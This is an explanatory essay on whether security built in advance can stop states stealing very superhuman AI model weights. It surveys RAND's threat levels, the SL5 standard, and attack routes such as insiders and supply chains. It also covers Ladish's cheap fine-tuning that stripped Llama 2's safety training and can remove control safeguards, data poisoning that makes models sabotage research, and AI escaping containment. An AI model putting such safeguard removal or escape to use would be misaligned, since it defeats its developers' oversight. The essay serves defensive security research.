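# Whether security built in advance can prevent the theft of very superhuman AI, and how far AI can help defend it

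## What would be stolen, who would steal it and how defences are graded

A modern AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, using huge amounts of computation and text, until the model's output becomes useful. The finished numbers are called the model weights. For the most capable models, the file that stores them is terabytes in size, which still fits on a handful of ordinary hard drives. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model without its developer.

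Companies and governments already have reasons to want such files. They would have far stronger reasons if the file held very superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including research and hacking. Nobody has built such a system. Because nobody can take back a copied file, people have to consider how to protect the system before they build it.

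### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how to protect a model's weights rather than its code or training data because the weights combine everything expensive about a model. It cited estimates of $78 million in training costs for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, a million dollars buys roughly 150 billion words of output.

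A stolen model is also outside the developer's control. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can watch what customers ask and cut them off. It can do neither with a copy on someone else's computers. The copy keeps its safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to remove.

In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan interviewed the director of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI can do for attackers, about a 2023 experiment. Ladish's team took Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published after a serious effort at safety training. They used a model that no longer refused anything to generate harmful questions with answers, then trained Llama 2 further on thousands of these examples. Llama 2 largely stopped refusing but could still follow instructions in general, and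 the process cost less than a couple of hundred dollars. Ladish tentatively explained that safety training leaves in place everything the model learned from the internet and only suppresses some of it, so a little more training brings it back. Llama 2 is weak by present standards, but the same reasoning applies to stronger models, because someone who can edit a model's weights can change its behaviour. Ladish added that safeguards for keeping the AI itself under control can be removed in the same way. A thief who is behind in a race has a motive to remove them, since they probably slow the system down.

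RAND names only two things that a thief with the weights would still need, computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout that determines how the model's weights combine. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and it is easier to steal than they are because it is small and many engineers know it. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, added some competence in machine learning to the list and called all of it "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

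That seems right for someone who wants to misuse a model, say for help with a biological weapon. It is less clearly right for a state that wants to match a rival, because much of the strategic value of very superhuman AI would come from running a great many copies at once, which takes data centres full of specialised chips. More thieves could therefore do serious harm with the file than could exploit it fully. Nevo made a related distinction when Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models makes a stolen one worthless. He said a newer model makes no difference to someone bent on one terrible act, but in a race between countries the theft loses some value as the leaders move on, though he thought it might still save the thief years.

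Besides a model's weights, a thief might go after algorithmic secrets (the methods used to build the model), or train a new model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights, unlike the other two, give their holder "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research.

### The order of events

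The dispute assumes that AI will progress from today's models to precursor models and then to very superhuman AI. Precursor models are well short of very superhuman AI but speed up AI research a good deal, and so lead towards it. "Security built before" means all the defensive work that people do during the first two periods, whether on data centres, hardware, software or staff vetting. The borders between periods are blurry, and a developer might only recognise afterwards that a model was a precursor. The precursor period could also be short, because research would be going faster.

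One view is that security built before very superhuman AI arrives can stop the theft of its weights. Another is that states would by then try so much harder to steal the weights that the earlier defences would fail. A third is that AI systems will make strong security much cheaper, so measures that now look ruinously expensive or slow will become practical. People who hold the third view can still disagree about whether that security will be enough.

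This discussion covers theft by people and states. Break-ins that AI agents commit on their own initiative are a separate problem, relevant here only where they weaken a defence or give a human thief an opportunity.

### Who might try

Whether anyone can secure the weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the common vocabulary for describing the threat. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes a system able to stop it.

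| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart them |
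| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people across several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most |

The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. The omission is large for an OC5 attacker, which also has infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, legal cover for its people, and the means to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs, despite having little money and often no hacking skill, because they have access and RAND judged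 that defending against them takes a comparable investment.

RAND chose these classes as points on a continuum, and the scale stops at a billion dollars. That was a sensible limit in 2024. The first two positions differ mainly over whether it is high enough for a file that a state might regard as decisive.

### What the levels require

SL1 and SL2 amount to competent ordinary practice, such as updating software promptly, using multifactor authentication, and keeping weights encrypted and on central servers. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

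SL3 is designed for an attacker who is already inside or has an unexpected way in. Few staff can access the weights, and only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. Two independent layers of defence protect the weights. At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose machines at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Where available, confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted and isolated, even from the machine's operator and even while a chip is using them. SL4 calls for four independent layers of defence.

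SL5 calls for eight. It also requires that everyone who enters be supervised and that all copies except those in production use be stored on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought some of the work might take years and would probably need help from the national security community. Even then, according to the table's last cell, a system "could plausibly claim to thwart most" attacks. Some could still succeed, and a thief would need only one successful attack.

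It is unclear how far to trust the upper end of the scale. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on nearly everything about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that both extremes are overstated. Known breaches show that standard industry practice is not enough, and states never got some of the secrets they badly wanted. Most of the argument about very superhuman AI concerns the wide range between these extremes.

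### Ways in

Few leaks of frontier model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND could point to one clear case and arguably a second. Someone posted Meta's first Llama model online in 2023, soon after Meta had given it to researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's clients leaked a Mistral model. Neither developer was guarding its weights closely, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a careful developer could stop a capable state. Attacks on other targets are better evidence.

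RAND collected such evidence for 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories that run from guessing passwords to military takeover. The experts scored each route for each class of attacker by its chance of success against an average technology company with SL1 security, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Success means real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker falls well short of obtaining them. An attacker usually needs only one unguarded route, so strong defences on one route do not make up for weak defences on another.

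The most familiar route is through software. An attacker sends an employee a message or lures them to a website, and a flaw in the browser or email program lets the attacker run code on the employee's computer. From there the attacker moves across the company's network to the servers that hold the weights, copies the file and sends it out. Each step may need its own flaw, and the most valuable kind is a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. RAND found market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million apiece. Using a single zero-day scores 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for states. A large supply of them scores 2 for the syndicates, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The size of the supply matters because three layers of defence that work well against an attacker with two zero-days don't work well against one with fifty. States can also get zero-days in ways that criminals can't. Chinese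 rules, for instance, oblige researchers to report the flaws they find to the government.

Insiders need no flaw at all. Nevo offered a small calculation. Suppose that a company gives 50 people full access to read the weights, and that its chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each of them. If the doubts are independent, the probability that none of the 50 leaks the file is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

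which leaves a chance of nearly two in three that somebody does. The calculation is crude, because a 2 per cent doubt about a colleague is not really a 2 per cent rate of theft. With 99.9 per cent confidence in each, the chance of no leak rises to 95 per cent. But with the original 98 per cent the company would have to cut the list to five people to get above 90. Hence the quarrel among RAND's experts over headcount: some wanted access for no more than the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Bribery and extortion both score 4 even for OC3. Getting an agent hired scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

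A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target buys. The best-known example began in 2019, when hackers whom investigators link to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds, a company whose software manages other organisations' networks. They tampered with the system that built the company's product, so its developers saw only their own code while customers received a version with a backdoor. About 18,000 organisations installed the update. The attackers picked out some 200, among them Microsoft and the Pentagon, attacked each one by hand, and stayed undetected for around 14 months. AI developers are exposed in the same way, perhaps more so. Nevo described the software that companies use to train models as "shockingly insecure", with sprawling dependencies on outside code. RAND gives this kind of attack a 4 for OC3 and a 5 for both classes above it.

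Physical attacks can be cheap. For $180 anyone can buy an ordinary-looking USB cable containing a small wireless device that lets an attacker control the computer it is plugged into. Someone has to leave the cable on a desk or in a drawer of spares, and an employee then has to plug it in. Nevo knew of no reported case of its use, though he pointed out that somebody must be buying it. Planting devices like this scores 4 from OC3 upwards. An armed break-in scores 4 for OC5 and no more than 2 for the other categories, and a military takeover scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for the others.

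RAND asked its experts to combine three judgments in each of those last scores: whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and the risk. The low score for military takeover surely reflects willingness in part, because no state in 2024 had reason to risk a war over a language model. If a state came to believe that stealing one file would settle its rivalry with another state, its scores on the violent and costly routes would go up even if its abilities had not improved.

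## The case that security built early can be enough

People who think early security can work argue that a model's weights are easier to defend than most targets, and that the defences can be ready in time if work on the slow parts starts now. They do not usually deny that capable states get into most of the places they target.

Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* is a full defence of the claim that security built early can be enough. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the essay soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He uses "security doomer", half-jokingly, for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls this view reasonable and gives much of the evidence for it. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications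 from the US government's personnel office, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran guarded it with great care.

### Why weights are easier to guard than a company

Brundage mainly argues that hardly anyone needs direct access to a model's weights. Customers already use models without receiving the weights, and he says almost nothing that a developer's own researchers do requires direct access either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sometimes let customers train a model further through an interface. Some of these interfaces have had flaws that let outsiders extract parts of a model, which he considers a solvable engineering problem. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company could limit direct access to a few dozen people. If Brundage is right about how few tasks require it, the limit would disrupt work less than its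 opponents fear.

The file is also big. Brundage imagines someone writing down a model's trillion numbers at one per second, which would take about 32,000 years, not the hundreds of thousands he gives. Computers copy much faster than that, but a developer can build a speed limit into the cables that leave the data centre.

Other things an AI company wants to protect are harder to confine. Customer records, product plans and code sit on many systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can give away a research insight in a brief conversation or on a screen that a visitor happens to see. Brundage expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much. He accepts this because a thief still needs computing hardware to turn a method into a model, and governments have some control over hardware. His optimism therefore covers only the weights of the most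 capable models. A rival with plenty of chips could still use stolen methods to train a similar model.

In his sketch of success, no weights leave a data centre unless several people approve the transfer. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only approved kinds of query and response, up to a daily volume, and anything else triggers a review. Guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded testers keep trying to break in. The developer can tighten or relax these measures to suit the model, since most models don't need them.

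Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it. That is more realistic than making theft impossible, but more valuable models would need stronger security. He expects training runs to cost more than Stuxnet, the attack on Natanz, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A billion is also the largest budget on RAND's scale. If a model cost $10 billion to build, its defences would have to make theft more than ten times as expensive as the largest operation RAND considered. Some thieves also couldn't recreate the model at any price, so the comparison wouldn't deter them.

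### Nuclear weapons, root keys and trading secrets

Brundage uses nuclear weapons to show that security sometimes succeeds. No terrorist has ever set one off in a city, though some have wanted to. He argues that guarding warheads isn't easy, even though they sit idle, because deterrence requires that they be available at any moment. Their keepers therefore have to reconcile access with protection, and he says they have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years doing so.

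This is good evidence that a state can keep a dangerous object for decades without losing it. Unlike with a warhead, though, a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months. A model in heavy use also runs on thousands of chips day and night, and the chips need the weights unencrypted while they compute. Nuclear secrecy also failed in part, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb, and the Soviet Union then built its own. That history fits Brundage's position well, since he expects the object to stay secure and much of the knowledge to leak.

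His other example, cryptography, comes closer because billions of people rely on it every day. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a chain of digital signatures that leads back to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites. The chain depends on a secret number, the authority's root private key. Anyone who stole that key could impersonate websites, and Brundage says it could be worth billions of dollars. Yet authorities routinely protect these keys from theft. He wants to make weights more like a safe in a deep vault, with good traffic still going in and out.

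Root keys resemble weights in that everyone can benefit from them without having access to them. But authorities typically keep a root key offline and use it rarely, while lesser keys, which they can revoke, do the daily signing. A developer has no equally good substitute for its weights. A smaller model can take over some of the work, but running the most capable model requires machines with its weights loaded. A root key also fits inside one small tamper-resistant device. However, a root key is easier to copy, since a spy could write it on a slip of paper, while the weights take up terabytes.

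*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, includes an example from private business. Several people told him that in an hour's conversation they could give a competitor enough to wipe out their trading firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets. This is hearsay, and the firms are mostly hiding from each other rather than from intelligence agencies, but it suggests that private companies can keep some secrets. But none of these precedents involves a large file in constant use that a powerful state wants more than anything else.

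### What strict security costs

Brundage thinks the main drawback of tighter security is that it slows companies down. If fewer employees can reach the weights, some of them will find it harder to contribute. If a company divides up its knowledge, fewer people look at any given research problem. He wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by half, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be untenable. He also rules out security clearances for everyone, because the leading American companies depend on many people who aren't citizens. He says some extreme measures could have "potentially infinite" costs, because they could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

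Companies therefore tighten security bit by bit, as far as they think they can afford. Brundage concedes that this won't stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expects very soon. He claims that strong protection for weights is possible, but that companies won't achieve it if each works alone.

He proposes sharing the cost. Governments and philanthropists could pay for research on confidential computing, which he says wasn't yet usable for production-size models or tested enough to trust. Tax credits could encourage chip companies to work faster. Engineers could publish well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use and fine-tune a model but not copy it. He hopes security will get cheaper with practice, as it did with single sign-on, which made logging in safer and easier. That's plausible, but he admits nobody knows how far the cost will fall.

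Aschenbrenner argues for sharing the slowdown from a national point of view. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown on its own loses ground to its competitors. If every American company accepts it, the country keeps 90 per cent of its pace, which he considers much better than having everything stolen. But someone has to make every company accept it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The paper rates self-regulation low on the security it would achieve for AI, and gives a high rating only to standards the government enforces. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, but they suggest that the nuclear precedent depends on compulsion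 as well as engineering.

### What has to start years ahead

Even if strict protection is possible and worthwhile, it takes time to build. In 2024 Aschenbrenner claimed that developing the infrastructure for weight security "probably takes many years of lead times". It would require new hardware and very different layouts for chip clusters, and he thought that people could get it right only through repeated cycles of building and fixing. A developer that started late would reach the edge of superintelligence and have to choose between continuing, which would hand the result to China, and pausing until its security was adequate. He also predicted that the US government would eventually demand strict security anyway, and that companies that had tightened security step by step would then slow down less than those starting from nothing.

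Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, also makes extreme security one of three main preparations in his plan for an AI developer. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

Aschenbrenner didn't list the work that would take "many years", but the SL5 Task Force has been more specific. This non-profit project was founded in March 2025 to work out how AI developers could reach RAND's highest security level, and its technical track has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies. In March 2026 the task force released version 0.1 of Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers only the requirements with long lead times. The standard is meant to defend against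 attackers in RAND's OC5 category. Its main use case is a company that is approaching fully automated AI research and so has an advanced precursor model.

Under the standard, all development, training and internal use of protected models happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. Systems can work directly with the weights only in weight enclaves inside that network. An enclave runs only software that staff have already tested and signed, so nobody can write code interactively there. If the model designs an experiment, machines elsewhere on the isolated network run it. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps the amount of data that can leave.

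This is a much more limited kind of use than Brundage's root keys have to support. The public can't reach anything on the SL5 network, so only its developer could use a protected model. Thiergart and colleagues expect more and more of such models' value to come from research inside the company, which makes this restriction easier to accept. A year earlier, in her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could continue to run models at all at SL5.

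The buildings have to come early because nobody can quickly add the necessary features to a finished data centre. The standard draws on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms in which people handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one unbroken barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through two sets of interlocking doors and leave wireless devices outside. Shielding blocks the radio signals that computers give off, from which a state could extract information, and special power equipment stops information from leaking through the power lines. Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion.

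Chips also take years to develop, and designers must include the security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Each chip has to carry a secret key from manufacture, refuse unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with other chips and resist physical tampering. It must also keep its host computer out of its memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues say that current products fall short. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the host's processor, and chip companies' threat models leave out physical attacks. A developer that wants stronger protection has to persuade the chip company to add it before the design is finished.

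A company also can't hire and vet a trustworthy workforce in a few weeks. The standard puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Employees at the lowest level go through baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Custodians of the weights, at the highest level, submit to interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after they leave, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Only custodians may enter the protected areas unescorted, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and two people must authorise any critical operation on the weights.

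### Where companies need a government

A private company can't do all of this on its own. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. To do better, companies may need classified contracts, information from the authorities or a new law. Only the government and its contractors can get the stronger class of network encryption device that the National Security Agency certifies. Companies must also be working for the government to use the Trusted Foundry programme, which could help them obtain reliable components. The standard lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but its drafters are unsure how much assurance that gives.

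Nevo thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a highly secure AI data centre without US government support. He wants the Defense or Energy Department to begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who estimates that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thinks only something like a government project could get the probability of theft into single digits. One anonymous estimate is thin evidence, but Aschenbrenner cites it even though he advocates starting early.

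The government's usual security methods suit the AI industry badly. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called American clearance procedures too slow for AI companies, and said that the strict separation of information typical of secret programmes would reduce their productivity too much. Engineers also don't want to move to the desert to live next to a data centre. The government would therefore have to adapt its methods, and someone would have to invent replacements for those that can't be adapted. This is a reason to begin early, but also to doubt that everything will be ready.

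*AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, reports what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society consider most important in AI security. Ranked by importance, a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth, public-private partnerships sixth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The panel was small, but its first choice was a measure to discourage attackers from trying rather than to strengthen the defences.

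### What can wait

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, without having to follow SL5 rules until they choose to. Thiergart and colleagues aim for activation within six months of that choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the institute's biography of Thiergart gives one to three. All three are goals rather than trial results. According to MATS, a research training programme in which Thiergart is a mentor, her team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers, which could produce better estimates.

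Nevo also recommends building the option first, and says that having it doesn't in itself slow AI progress. The plan depends on telling slow work from fast. The standard includes only the slow work, but its logic suggests roughly this division:

| Part of the defence | Needs years | Can change within months |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielding, unbroken walls, secure entrances | Lists of who may enter |
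| Chips | Isolated memory, built-in keys, tamper protection | The set of signed programs that may run |
| Staff | A vetting system, a pool of people who have passed it | Who has access to a particular model |
| Network | Separate networks, tools that let researchers work without the file | The cap on outgoing data, which models count as protected |

The fast changes work only where someone has already made the slow ones. A company with one hardened building can protect only as many copies of a model as that building can run. If it needs ten times the computing power to stay competitive, it must either use less secure sites or fall behind.

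Weights can also be stolen before they reach a secure site. Nevo suggests that the pilot sites could serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out, after training, to be critical. By then the weights will have spent months on ordinary systems, and moving them will protect them only if nobody has already taken a copy.

### Whether a design made now will fit

Engineers who design security today have to guess at an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Much of their work should carry over, because walls, radio shielding and vetted staff don't depend on how the model works. Other parts do. For example, the cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if they are much larger than the output that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers would need different controls if that weren't the case.

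The rule that each enclave must stay on one site could cause more trouble. Transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media if they exceed the cap. The drafters accept that this could make training a model across several sites infeasible, and speculate about carrying updates between sites once a day. If very superhuman AI needed more chips than one site could hold, a developer would be under great pressure to relax the rule just when it mattered most.

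Incoming data is another weakness. Training needs text and code from outside, and an attacker can plant material in it that makes a model misbehave or sabotage its developer's research. The standard requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but its drafters say that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated adversaries and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs.

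They expect to revise all this, so they labelled it version 0.1. Rules are easy to revise, but a chip with a flaw in its circuits may need replacing. Aschenbrenner warns that attackers regularly defeat hardware encryption through side channels, indirect clues such as a chip's power use or timing. So he wouldn't rely on hardware encryption without other layers of defence.

Thiergart herself doubts that any design could keep a superintelligent AI from eventually escaping, though she thinks strong containment could delay it. A thief with a very capable AI of his own might pose a similar problem, and in that case early security would work only for a limited time, even if everyone built it correctly.

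The design also has to match the effort attackers make, and the standard goes no higher than OC5. In 2024, Aschenbrenner took some comfort in thinking that defenders need only stay ahead of the effort China is actually making, and that China probably hadn't yet grasped what superintelligence would mean.

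## The case that attackers would try far harder

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that rival governments would understand the importance of AI within a few years, and that AI would then become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world. He pictured them spending billions of dollars, employing thousands of people and, in the extreme, using special operations teams to infiltrate American AI companies. If he is right, a developer could carry out every measure in the SL5 standard and still have its model weights stolen.

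### A scale built around present operations

RAND's highest class of attacker, OC5, covers operations that states already run, and Thiergart and colleagues adopted it for their SL5 standard. Yet they say that the models the standard is mainly meant to protect could have "significant implications for geopolitics". They are therefore defending a new kind of asset against the effort that states make to get older kinds. SL5 is not designed to stop an operation ten times as large as OC5, with ten thousand people and ten billion dollars.

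A $10 billion operation would be extraordinary. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. But $10 billion is small next to a great power's military budget. There are also many hackers to recruit from. A former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000, though presumably few of them have the rare expertise of an OC5 team.

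*When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, discusses how to use AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. One commenter complained that the post's plan neglected security. The commenter wanted SL5 for the weights as soon as AI was that powerful. Soon afterwards, in the commenter's view, the developer would need equally strong protection for algorithmic secrets and against outsiders using the model on the developer's own machines, for example to design weapons. The commenter added that SL5 only covers top-priority attacks, and that developers might soon have to withstand an attack of unprecedented effort.

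Another user, jbash, who used to work in formal security, answered that security against states doesn't exist. The first commenter then defined security as "state-proof" if even one of China's top three efforts would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. "You're not going to get 80 percent two-year protection against that, period," jbash replied, adding that the only thing that would work was not to create the target.

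The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. jbash had taken "top three" to mean the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state, comparable to its own survival. The commenter meant the three most important cyberattacks of the year, which is roughly OC5. After they cleared this up, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use for two years against such an attack.

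jbash gave several reasons. RAND's list leaves out many standard techniques of espionage, though jbash did not name them. Formal security levels tend to measure how well an organisation enforces its policy, and the policy may itself have holes. And companies would never accept the isolation and the supply-chain rules that RAND describes. In jbash's experience, organisations that ask for very high assurance refuse once they hear what it takes, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

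This is one practitioner's judgment, and jbash did not derive the 80 per cent claim from anything, but estimates from RAND's own experts varied just as widely. The commenter's target is also less ambitious than it sounds, because a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft in two years becomes a 23 to 43 per cent chance in five if the yearly risk stays constant.

A developer could have SL5 security in place when AI multiplies researchers' productivity fivefold or more, and something stronger within a year. That would probably still leave more risk than anyone should accept. A stricter plan would aim for less than a 5 per cent chance that anyone steals the most important models.

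### Why the file would be worth so much more

A state that steals an ordinary chatbot gains a useful product. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do the work of AI researchers, just before AI research speeds up dramatically. He argues that China could put copies to work immediately, even if its own companies had been far behind, and that America's lead would vanish.

A state that is behind might never catch up without stealing the model. Suppose a country is one year behind the leader, and the leader's research speeds up tenfold. During the year the follower needs to build the same model, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in ten years at its old pace. A country in second place can normally hope to catch up by buying or imitating the leader's technology, but here the gap would grow while it tried.

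The country would also have reason to fear for its safety, because the leader could use the same AI for weapons research. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even a few months in superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage. Someone who believes this would consider a billion dollars a very small price for stealing the weights if the alternative is living under a rival's military superiority, perhaps permanently.

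A lot depends on how much AI speeds up progress. If progress depends more on chips and experiments than on researchers' labour, ten times the labour produces much less than ten times the progress, and a follower with plenty of chips stays closer to the leader. The LessWrong commenter acknowledged this possibility and conceded that fully state-proof security might then matter less.

But states act on what they believe, and they may see decisive military value in an AI system that has none or miss it in one that has it. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) makes this point and compares the situation with the early development of nuclear weapons, when states feared that their rivals would get there first. Attackers' effort could therefore surge before very superhuman AI exists, while a developer is still building the defences meant for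 it. It could also surge late or not at all, if officials dismiss the idea of such AI.

A government may be most dangerous if it recognises the stakes late. A government that notices early can build its own data centres, hire researchers and place spies patiently. If it notices only when a rival is months from success, it has no time for these. Its leaders may approve attacks they would normally rule out, including ones that risk open conflict, because they think waiting is worse.

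### What ten times the effort does to the odds

A simple formula shows how much a surge could matter. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real target. Let *E* be the attacker's useful spending and *H* the hardness of the target, both in billions of dollars. Then

$$P(\text{theft}) = 1 - e^{-E/H}$$

The formula assumes that each extra dollar is as likely to succeed as the one before it, provided all earlier spending has failed. *H* measures the attacker's costs, not the defender's. When the attacker has spent *H*, the chance of theft is 63 per cent.

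If a target has a hardness of $5 billion, an attacker who spends $1 billion, the top of RAND's scale, has about an 18 per cent chance of success. An attacker who spends $10 billion has about an 86 per cent chance. To bring that back to 18 per cent, the defender has to raise the hardness to $50 billion, ten times the original.

The LessWrong commenter's standard for state-proof security implies a hardness close to the $5 billion figure. If an OC5 operation spends its full $1 billion budget and fails 80 to 90 per cent of the time, the target's hardness is between about $4.5 billion and $9.5 billion. An operation ten times as large would have a 65 to 89 per cent chance of stealing the weights. So a defence can meet the commenter's standard and still probably fail in a surge. Limiting the larger operation's chance of success to 5 per cent would require a hardness of about $195 billion.

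The spending itself depends on what the attacker thinks the weights are worth. Call that value *V*. An attacker who weighs costs against gains keeps spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar's worth of chance. If *V* is greater than *H*, this happens at

$$E = H \ln(V/H), \qquad P(\text{theft}) = 1 - \frac{H}{V}$$

If the hardness is $5 billion, an attacker who values the file at $6.1 billion spends $1 billion, and one who values it at $37 billion spends $10 billion. A sixfold rise in value therefore leads to a tenfold rise in spending. The second equation is worse for the defender because the odds depend only on the ratio of hardness to value. If the file becomes a hundred times more valuable, it must become a hundred times harder to steal for the odds to stay the same.

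There are two reasons to distrust these results. First, the formula assumes that spending more always improves an attacker's chance of success, but some defences may be impossible to defeat by spending more. Second, nobody knows *H* for a real AI company. RAND's experts disagree about the most capable states, which amounts to disagreeing about whether *H* is enormous or tiny.

### What a state can raise in weeks

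A government can approve $10 billion quickly, but some of the things it wants to buy take years to obtain. The table sorts the main kinds of effort by rough estimates of how fast they can grow.

| Kind of effort | How fast it can grow | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money for bribes, job offers and bought zero-days | Days or weeks | Few people have useful access, and few good flaws are for sale |
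| Appetite for risk | As soon as leaders decide | Fear of retaliation |
| Threats against staff or their families | Weeks | The attacker must find out who has access |
| Use of stored zero-days | Days | The stock is finite, and each use may reveal the flaw |
| Sabotage or armed force | Weeks or months | Risk of war, and damage to the file itself |
| Implants in chips and network equipment | Years | The attacker must reach the part before the developer installs it |
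| Access through software suppliers | A year or more | The attacker must break into a supplier and wait for an update |
| Recruited or planted spies | Years | Hiring, vetting and promotion take time |

States could increase their effort quickly, mostly by using capabilities they already have but hold back. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said he thinks advanced states can compromise almost any target but choose carefully because doing so is expensive. Once a defender notices a zero-day and fixes the flaw, the attacker has to spend millions of dollars on another. An agency therefore saves its best tools for several targets and future crises. If it decides that one target matters more than all the others combined, it can use everything at once.

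The slow kinds of effort are harder to judge, because a state may have started them years ago for some other reason. RAND cites a newspaper report that in 2011 American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations and had plans to place millions of implants. A state with that kind of network can attack one more target with much less effort than a newcomer, because it already has the access.

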